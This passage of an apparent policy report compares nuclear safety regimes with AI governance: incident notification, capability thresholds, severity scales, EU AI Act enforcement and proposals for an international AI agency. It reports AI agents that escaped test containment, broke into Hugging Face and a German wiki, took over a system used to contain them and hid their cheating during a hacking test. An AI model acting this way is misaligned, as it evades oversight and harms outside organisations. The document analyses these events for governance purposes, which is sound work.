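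Fifty states signed it in Vienna the same day, including the Soviet Union, the United States and China, according to the IAEA's *List of Signatories* (1986). Afghanistan is not on that list, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records that it signed that day too, which would make 51. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, so it was in force a month later. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

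Under Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), a state must report an accident at a reactor or another listed facility if it releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention gives no dose, quantity or severity level for this test, and the state where the accident happens decides whether it is met.

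The treaty is much more precise about what a report should contain. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident at once. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about the cause, the quantity and type of material released, the weather, the measures it has taken to protect people, and how the release is likely to develop. Each party keeps a contact point available around the clock. States may also report accidents that fall outside Article 1.

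This vague trigger works partly because neighbours can detect radiation themselves. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. A government that keeps quiet about a large release therefore risks having its neighbours detect and publicise it.

### Two companies' thresholds for the same danger

The most developed measures of AI hazard are the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the higher of the two levels it uses. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types of weapon and a higher one for new types. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had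 not crossed the higher one.

OpenAI also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, so its wording can be compared with Anthropic's. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in 2026.

| Point of comparison | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level: who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
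| Lower level: how much help | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Significant" help, with no baseline year in the threshold |
| Lower level: what they can do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Make or obtain, and also deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Higher level: who gets help | An expert, or nobody, if the model can run the whole production process itself | For example, a moderately funded team with expert support |
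| Higher level: what they can do | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did |

The first line is almost identical, but the others could lead to different ratings for the same model. A model that helped a student grow a dangerous organism but gave no useful help with spreading it could reach OpenAI's lower level but not Anthropic's. OpenAI's lower level also becomes easier to reach each year, because new models are compared with the tools available in 2021, even though ordinary search engines and public AI tools have improved since then.

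At the higher level, OpenAI includes a model that can make a dangerous agent on its own with laboratory equipment. Anthropic's threshold is about helping people, so its staff would have to decide whether a fully automated process counts as helping. Neither company gives a number for "meaningful" or "significant".

These thresholds also differ from INES levels because they describe what a model could do, while INES levels describe what happened in an event. A "Critical" rating is more like the amount of radioactive material inside a reactor, which shows how bad an accident could be but not whether one has occurred. INES uses the worst possible accident to set the highest level for an event in which nobody was harmed, and an AI event scale could use capability ratings in the same way.

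### The trial with 153 novices

Anthropic began applying stronger biological protections to leading models in May 2025, and OpenAI did so in July. Both described this as a precaution and did not claim to have proved that a model had crossed the threshold. That summer, researchers were testing whether AI models gave novices much practical help.

In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use AI models or the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. The researchers fixed their main measure in advance, and the investigators did not know which group a participant was in.

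Only 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it finished the core set of tasks, or about four people against five. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

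This could be evidence that the danger was exaggerated, or that AI gave modest help that the trial was too small to confirm. The main result can't distinguish well between the two because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial also doesn't exactly answer OpenAI's question, because its comparison group used the internet of 2025, which probably helped them more than the 2021 tools in OpenAI's baseline would have.

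The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared more than a year later. Better models might give clearer instructions or spot more mistakes, but they might not help with problems of manual skill. Only another trial could show whether they do, and its results would probably come too late for the models it tested. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

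### What counts as an AI incident

Lawmakers and researchers have tried to define AI incidents by their effects, their causes or the claims they disprove. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research proposes that before releasing a model, a developer should write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. Anything that later weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. Ortega models this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also count near misses.

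His definition avoids the need for a common hazard scale because it judges incidents against each developer's own claims. But a developer that claims less has less to report. If one company argues that its model can't break into a business network and another makes no such claim, a break-in by either model would count as an incident only for the first.

| Definition | What triggers it | Does it cover the Hugging Face break-in? |
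|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the code of practice for developers | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Probably under the code, if the rules apply to tests before release, which lawyers dispute |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Among other things, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception | Unclear; nobody reported an injury, and the agents hid their cheating during a test of hacking |
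| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in the argument for releasing a model | Only in part, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model |

These definitions determine whether an event counts but don't grade its severity any further. Although all of them concern severe harm, they also differ on whether the most closely studied AI incident so far counts.

A United Nations panel has also defined loss of control. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts come from all regions. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, examines the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI agent. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist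 Yoshua Bengio, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together that summer in a real system.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control, but gives no probability or date for a severe case and makes no recommendations. It also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. That is an argument for sharing reports now, because nobody can design a good scale from a handful of cases.

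Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a problem with the models' goals. The panel acknowledged that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity and called this the immediate lesson, but it was more concerned that training might give agents goals of their own. The choice of explanation affects how people judge severity, because better engineering would remove most of the danger if the cause was a badly built test environment, but if models learned the behavior in training, the same danger exists wherever companies use similar models.

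Other researchers use lists of warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the break-in to indicators such as acquiring resources without authorisation and pursuing a goal in ways the AI's designers did not intend. Such a list helps investigators describe an event, but it does not show whether an event with two indicators is worse than an event with one.

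### Rating the Hugging Face break-in

An INES-like scale for AI could keep the three criteria and the rule that the highest rating on any of them sets the level. The first would cover harm to people and to systems outside the AI company, the second the company's control over its own agents, and the third the layers of protection that failed. Nuclear raters exclude deliberate attacks, but an AI scale would have to include them, because an AI agent that breaks into another company is both the equipment that failed and the intruder.

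The table shows what three of the levels might require. The rating in the bottom row stops at Level 3, as it does in INES.

| Criterion | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and outside systems | Agents enter an outside system and the owner can repair the damage | Someone is injured or an owner permanently loses important data | Someone dies or an essential service fails |
| Control inside the company | Agents break the limits of a test but staff can stop them | Agents take over a system that staff use to contain or monitor them | Staff cannot reliably constrain or stop the agents |
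| Layers of defence | Some layers fail, and the worst likely outcome is moderate | Most layers fail, and the worst likely outcome is severe | Not available |

Two raters with the same published facts would probably both choose Level 2 on the first criterion. Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, but nobody reported an injury or the failure of an essential service.

They could easily disagree on the second. Rater A chooses Level 2 because no agent is known to have defied an order to stop. Staff could have ended the tests at any time, but didn't because they had not understood what was happening. A also considers the software service that the agents took over to be ordinary office equipment. Rater B considers it part of the containment because it was the agents' only permitted connection to the outside. Staff also closed the flaws they knew about in early July and restarted the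 tests, and agents escaped again within days. To B, this is a failed attempt to constrain the agents, so the event meets the panel's definition of loss of control and belongs at Level 4.

On the third criterion, A thinks that agents looking for a way to cheat on a test were unlikely to cause a disaster. A starts at Level 1 and adds a level because staff had not acted on earlier warnings. B counts four layers that failed: the separation between agents, the limits on their internet access, the response to alarms, and OpenAI's monitoring, which noticed the trouble only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. B also assumes that skilled hacking agents with their usual protections switched off could have attacked something much more important, and chooses Level 3.

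| Criterion | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| People and outside systems | 2 | 2 |
| Control inside the company | 2 | 4 |
| Layers of defence | 2 | 3 |
| Final rating (the highest) | 2, "incident" | 4, "accident with local consequences" |

Two levels on INES mean roughly a hundredfold difference in severity, and a newspaper would report an incident under one rating and an accident under the other. Neither rater made a mistake. A clearer rule would settle part of the disagreement, such as one that counts a repair as a failure to constrain agents if they get around it within a month. Some of it depends on facts that outsiders don't have. OpenAI kept its response to the warnings out of METR's investigation, and that response is the most important evidence for the second criterion. The worst likely outcome depends on the abilities of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

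Capability ratings could help with the third criterion if governments agreed on them. A break-in by a model rated "Critical" for hacking could reach Level 3, while one by a weaker model would reach only Level 1 or 2. Raters would argue less about hypothetical disasters, although they would depend on the company's own assessment of its model unless an AI safety institute had checked it.

Under the nuclear system, an official of the country where an event happens submits the rating. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the United States would have rated this event, but it has no AI regulator to do so. Cross-border cases would be harder. For accidents during the transport of radioactive material, the IAEA suggests that the country where the consequences occur is usually best placed to report. The same approach would suit AI because the victim's government has less reason to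 play down the event.

A scale could also do harm if people used it to rank companies. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching through a very large number of test logs, and a company that never searched would have no incidents to report. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. The number of rated events might therefore mainly reflect which companies were looking. The IAEA's rule against using INES for comparisons would be even more necessary in AI.

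### Whether an agreed scale has to come first

International nuclear reviews began before there was an agreed severity scale, so the nuclear history doesn't support waiting for agreed AI hazard levels before starting international reviews, even though two careful people can differ by two levels. The IAEA arranged its evaluation of the DIORIT reactor 30 years before INES existed, and OSART missions had been running for seven years when experts created the scale. In 1986 governments accepted a duty to report accidents without any severity levels.

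Nuclear reviewers already had a unit of dose and agreed that they were trying to prevent a large release of radiation. AI experts have no such agreement, so a reviewer who worries mostly about biological weapons might judge a company very differently from one who worries mostly about runaway agents. But dose is central to only one of the ten subjects in a normal OSART review, radiation protection, and matters much less to how managers supervise maintenance or train new staff. AI reviewers with different fears can still agree that someone should have the authority to stop a test and that staff should know who it is.

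After a summit with China in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Neither government published a severity scale for the channel. The 1986 convention suggests that they could manage without one at first. Either country could agree to notify the other when an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered the other's computers without permission, or is likely to. As in the convention, the notifying country could then use a short form to report the time, the type of system, the suspected cause, what the system might do next and how to block it.

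AI has no counterpart to the Swedish detectors, however. The victim of a break-in may notice an intruder, as Hugging Face did, but may not know that it was an AI agent or which company ran it. Either government could therefore stay silent with less risk of exposure than the Soviet Union faced in 1986. Each would also have to learn about incidents from its own companies before reporting them, and both might suspect that a reported accident had been a deliberate attack. A severity level would not solve these problems. Named contact points and a habit of reporting small events would probably help more, because officials would have some experience of each other's reports before a serious one arrived.

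Some other kinds of review do need a shared yardstick.

| Kind of review | Does it need a shared yardstick? |
|---|---|
| Visits that examine management, staffing and emergency plans | No; reviewers can use agreed good practice and the company's own rules |
| Written questions about safety frameworks | No; differences between thresholds are a good subject for questions |
| Investigation of an incident | No for establishing the facts, but yes for telling the public how serious it was |
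| A duty to notify other governments | Only a shared trigger, which can be a list of events |
| Comparison of test results from different institutes | Yes; the institutes need common tests and common ways of running them |
| Rules that require protections or stop a release | Yes; a company must be able to tell in advance whether the rule applies |

The last row matters most to companies. A reviewer who gives advice can explain a judgement and listen to objections, but a company that faces a fine or a ban can reasonably ask for a definition that two officials would apply in the same way. Phrases such as "meaningful help" and "reliably stop" don't yet meet that standard, so governments need to do more work on measurement to set binding limits than to start visiting one another's companies.

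Policymakers don't have to wait for precise estimates before acting. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm. They recommend measures that are useful however likely the harm is, such as reducing weaknesses and limiting how far damage can spread. A review team could check several of these without rating any hazard. For example, it could ask whether a company can isolate a compromised test environment within an hour, and have its staff demonstrate it.

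## European peer review backed by law, in nuclear safety and in AI

European Union (EU) law requires member governments to review one another's nuclear safety, but the reviewers' findings are only advisory. Since August 2026, the EU has also been able to examine AI developers without their invitation. Its AI law makes companies answer to a public authority, and peers play almost no part in it.

### The stress tests after Fukushima

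Two weeks after the 2011 tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, EU leaders asked for a new safety assessment of every nuclear power plant in the Union. In May, the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), the national regulators' joint body, agreed with the European Commission on the method for these assessments, which became known as the stress tests. Inspectors normally check whether a plant meets its design rules. In the stress tests, engineers assumed that an earthquake or flood had exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand and that the plant had lost power and cooling. They then worked out how long the operators would have before the fuel was damaged.

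Operators assessed their own plants by the end of October 2011, and national regulators checked the work and published reports by the end of the year. In early 2012 about 80 reviewers, mostly from other countries' regulators, questioned these reports. They then visited each participating country and at least one of its plants. The 17 countries included Switzerland and Ukraine, which are outside the EU.

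In October 2012 the Commission summarised the results for the EU's 132 reactors. It found no technical reason to close any plant, but nearly all needed improvements. At 121 reactors, operators had to install or improve earthquake instruments. At 81, they did not keep emergency equipment where it would survive a general disaster. Thirty-two had no filtered vents, which release pressure from a reactor building while trapping most of the radioactive material. The Commission put the cost of the upgrades at €10 billion to €25 billion. Countries published action plans, and ENSREG reviewed them in 2013 and again in 2015.

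No law obliged anyone to take part in the stress tests. They went from an agreed method to a finished peer review in eleven months because every government wanted to reassure its public after an accident. The results depended heavily on the operators' own calculations, and the visiting reviewers could check only a sample of these.

### What the nuclear directive made compulsory

A 2009 EU directive, which governments must write into national law, requires the ten-yearly reviews of regulators. EU countries now mostly use IRRS missions for these reviews. In July 2014, governments amended the directive to add a duty modelled on the stress tests. At least every six years, they must choose a safety topic together. Each country must then assess its own installations on that topic, invite all the others to review the assessment, follow up on the relevant findings and publish the main results. After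 an accident that requires emergency measures outside a plant, the country must also invite an international review without undue delay.

The Commission's 2013 proposal would have let it choose the review topic if governments could not agree, and call for a verification mission to a country that was slow to act on the peers' recommendations. Governments removed both powers and left the Commission as an observer.

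The first topical review, in 2017 and 2018, covered ageing, or how metal, concrete and cables weaken over decades. Sixteen EU countries took part, along with Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. They reported on electrical cables, hidden pipes, reactor vessels and concrete containment structures. Regulators and members of the public sent in questions, and the participants discussed the answers at a week-long workshop in Luxembourg in May 2018.

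The reviewers found no major weakness in how countries managed ageing at power plants. The main gap was research reactors, for which many countries had no systematic ageing programme. The reviewers also expected operators to inspect buried pipes whenever other work exposed them, and to watch for ageing during long construction delays and shutdowns. ENSREG published the findings for each country, which the members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety do not do. The countries produced action plans in September 2019 and reported on their progress in 2021. The second review, on fire protection, began in 2023.

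The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice if it refuses to hold a review. It would have a much weaker case against a government that held the review and rejected a finding, since the directive requires only "appropriate" follow-up and each country judges what that means. The peers cannot shut a reactor or change its licence conditions, because licensing remains a national power. The directive therefore guarantees that the review happens, that other regulators can ask questions and that the public sees an outcome, but it relies on the national regulator to act on the findings.

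### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The model's provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the duties also cover companies based outside the EU that place models on its market.

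The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, explains how to meet the duties. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office and reassess it at least once a year. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining which risks they examined and why they consider them acceptable. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

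Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. Each company chooses its own evaluators, so even under a binding law this step resembles the invitations that METR receives.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance by following the code, which reduces their paperwork. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways. The list of 21 full signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the large Chinese developers.

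The code also needs updating. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting ask for regular reviews, such as every two years, and for faster updates in emergencies. If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow nearly fiftyfold in two years. The signatories discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The taskforce is the closest thing to a peer group in the European AI system, but its members discuss the rules in general and do not review one another.

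### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for refusing access or supplying incomplete information.

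*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request access to an AI model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, with any level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging so that its staff cannot see which tests the Commission is running. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it sees initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. A company accused of an infringement has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings.

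METR's staff at Anthropic have similar access, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and the company may object to its choice. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in the previous 12 months. This counts against the people who know the companies' systems best, though it does not automatically exclude METR or the organisations embedded at OpenAI. An EU scientific panel can also send the Commission alerts about risks.

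The AI Office is small for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU has since announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. If the Office cannot examine every major release itself, it will rely on companies' reports and on evaluators the companies chose.

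### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of these powers concerns the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

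On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU.

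The companies' best legal defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an unreleased model, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the Act did not cover them. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and the agents' escape does not fit that definition well.

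The Commission takes a broader view, saying in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the duties apply across a model's "entire lifecycle", beginning with its main training run. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that nobody has settled how it applies to unreleased models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

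The Commission would probably have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents and was already on sale. A company that sells a model must assess its risks, and the model's behaviour in a test is relevant evidence. But if the research exemption covers everything else, a developer could avoid scrutiny of its riskiest work by doing it before release. Nuclear law has no comparable gap, since research reactors need licences too, and the European review of ageing found the main weakness in those reactors. Even a successful case might change little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can shut down the model in question and carry on with another.

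### Two kinds of compulsion

| Question | Nuclear safety directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must submit? | Governments and their regulators | Companies, most of them foreign for the strongest models |
| Who examines them? | Regulators from other countries | The Commission, with experts it appoints |
| What is compulsory? | Self-assessment, inviting peers, follow-up and publication | Risk assessment, incident reports, access and corrective measures |
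| What is advisory? | The peers' findings | The code of practice, although companies must otherwise show compliance some other way |
| Who can stop the activity? | The national regulator | The Commission, but only within the EU market |
| What does the public see? | National reports and main findings | Whatever the Commission or the company chooses to publish, apart from formal decisions |

Under the nuclear directive, every reviewer's country is also reviewed. French regulators who ask hard questions about Swedish pipes will have to answer questions about their own. This reciprocity keeps the demands reasonable and lets all the participants learn something. But an American AI company facing the Commission cannot question it in return, and the US government may see the case as a foreign power disciplining an American industry.

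The Commission has leverage over foreign companies because they want to sell in the European market. This helped even before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In spring 2026 OpenAI gave it access to a new model, though it was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that from August the Commission would "ensure" access if needed, according to IAPP. But a company can choose not to sell a model in Europe, whereas a European government cannot leave the topical reviews without giving up nuclear installations or its EU membership.

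### Whether enforcement makes developers more candid

One argument for enforcement is that companies left out information when nobody could fine them. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI agents also took over a disused German wiki for two months and filled it with about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. The company sent the Commission a report on the wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

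The code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The wiki fits none of these categories well, since no data was stolen and nobody has shown measurable damage. A gap in the rules may therefore explain part of the silence, and a more precise list of events could close it.

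The danger of enforcement is that a company's honest report may become evidence against it. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this does not rule out a fine. A company's lawyers might compare the risks of reporting an incident and hiding it. If a reported incident leads to a fine R with probability q, and a hidden one comes to light with probability p and leads to a fine H, then the expected fine is lower for reporting when qR < pH. If half of reported incidents led to fines and one in five hidden ones came to light, the fine for a hidden incident would have to be more than 2.5 times the fine for a reported one to make reporting cheaper. The same 3% ceiling applies to both fines, so the Commission can create this difference only by going easier on companies that report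 promptly.

The Commission can also make violations more likely to be discovered. It can interview company staff and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune. These tools matter more than the size of the fine when most of the evidence is inside the company. Members of the European Parliament have therefore asked the AI Office to use its powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves (Benton, 2026).

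A second worry is that companies will stop inviting outsiders whose reports could help a regulator build a case. So far they have not. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their embedded assessors after the AI Office had begun asking questions, though other pressures, including from Washington, may explain their decisions. Companies can also still limit what an assessor examines, as OpenAI did with METR.

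Enforcement may reduce what the public learns. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that incident reports under the code go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. Anthropic published its first three incidents three days before the Commission's powers began. A company under formal investigation has a reason to tell the Commission more and everyone else less, including rival developers who could learn from its mistakes. The nuclear directive avoids this by requiring governments to publish the main results of their topical reviews.

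Nuclear plants accept advisory visits even though the regulator that can punish them also receives the reports, partly because a finding usually leads to a repair rather than a fine. The Commission could encourage similar openness among AI companies by stating in advance that it will treat prompt reporting and completed repairs as reasons to reduce a penalty, and keep its heaviest fines for companies that conceal an incident or ignore a known danger. It may already consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. It could also require companies to publish a short account of each serious incident once the investigation closes, with security details removed.

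## Proposals for an international AI agency

The European Commission can force a developer to change a model only if the developer wants to sell it in Europe. People who want rules with a wider reach often propose an international agency. Many call it an "IAEA for AI", but they don't all want to copy the same part of the IAEA.

### Which parts of the IAEA the proposals copy

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies. Some of these bodies would set standards and give advice, as the IAEA does. In 2023, for example, Ho and colleagues proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organisation that would set international standards and help governments apply them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed a forum in a neutral country that would start with non-binding rules.

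Other proposals draw on nuclear safeguards, including inspections, rather than on safety review. Altman and colleagues called for an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and limit how widely companies deploy them. Guest would rely on checks built into chips and on site visits. Nindler would let the UN Security Council back the agency with force in extreme cases.

Other proposals copy the nuclear model of offering help in exchange for compliance. Hatz describes one of these, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which takes its name and design from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold essential inputs, such as advanced chips, from countries that don't join.

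Hatz sorts 43 works into four groups, on the early history of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. International safety review belongs partly to the last two and has no group of its own. This may help explain why some proposals don't clearly distinguish the IAEA's two jobs.

### What the IAEA offered its members

Governments joined the IAEA partly because it could help them obtain nuclear technology. The agency's mandate under its Statute is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. As Backovsky and Bryson point out in *Going Nuclear?*, its work covers medicine and farming as well as power plants. The agency also gives states and their industries extensive technical help.

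States that took the IAEA's help accepted its conditions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later gave states a much stronger incentive to accept inspection. It forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material, so a country that refused inspection could lose its foreign supply of reactor fuel.

Governments never had an incentive that strong to accept safety reviews. They invited safety teams for expert advice, often at a low price, or to reassure the public after an accident.

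An AI agency would struggle to repeat the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1957, the countries that wanted help with nuclear technology were also the ones the agency meant to check. The AI companies whose tests went wrong in 2026 are American, and the United States doesn't need anyone's help to get AI. An agency that offered other incentives would attract different members.

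| Possible incentive | Who would want it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Countries that import them | The few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines |
| Shared computing centres and training | Countries without an AI industry | Governments, companies and foundations |
| Access to members' markets | Countries that export AI products | Large importing economies acting together |
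| One review that many governments accept | Frontier developers | AI safety institutes and regulators |
| Advice after an incident | Developers and governments that have lost public trust | Experienced reviewers from other countries |

Participants in a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An agency could run the pools and ask users to accept a safety review in return. But this would not reach frontier developers, who have their own chips, just as the IAEA's early safety inspections did not reach anyone who didn't need its help.

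A single widely accepted review would appeal to AI developers. Belfield notes that companies don't want to send slightly different information to a dozen governments or sit through many evaluations that produce the same evidence. If one visit satisfied ten governments, a company would have a commercial reason to invite the reviewers. Those governments would first have to trust one another's testers.

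### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would examine countries rather than companies. According to *International AI Institutions*, it would set standards for overseeing AI and certify the jurisdictions that met them. Each government would set up its own regulator to oversee companies, and governments that could not yet do this could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

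The plan is modelled on bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering controls. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise aviation safety, and other governments may restrict flights by airlines from a country that does badly. Ports can detain foreign ships that break the International Maritime Organization's rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sends assessors from its members to review other members' defences against money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries more cautiously.

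FATF reviews resemble IRRS missions, except that a country on a FATF list may find it harder and more expensive to move money.

For AI, the penalty would be a trade barrier. Members would apply it to uncertified countries and to countries whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Without the second rule, a developer in an uncertified country could sell its model through a software company in another country.

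How much this would hurt depends on who has already joined. Suppose a country's AI companies earn R a year abroad, members account for a share s of those sales, and meeting the standards costs the companies C a year. Joining is profitable when sR is greater than C. If, for illustration, R were $40 billion and C were $4 billion, members would need to buy more than a tenth of the country's AI exports. Each new member raises s for the countries still outside, so the pressure to join is weakest at the start. It is weakest of all for the United States, whose companies have a huge home market that foreign barriers don't affect. Members might also hesitate to shut out American models that their own businesses use every day.

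The plan therefore needs at least one very large economy to join early. One advantage for both the United States and China is that foreign officials would study the regulator's work without entering the laboratories, which lowers the risk that trade secrets leak. Both countries already belong to FATF and accept its reviews. But the United States would have to create an AI regulator and then let other countries judge it.

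### An agency that controls access to chips

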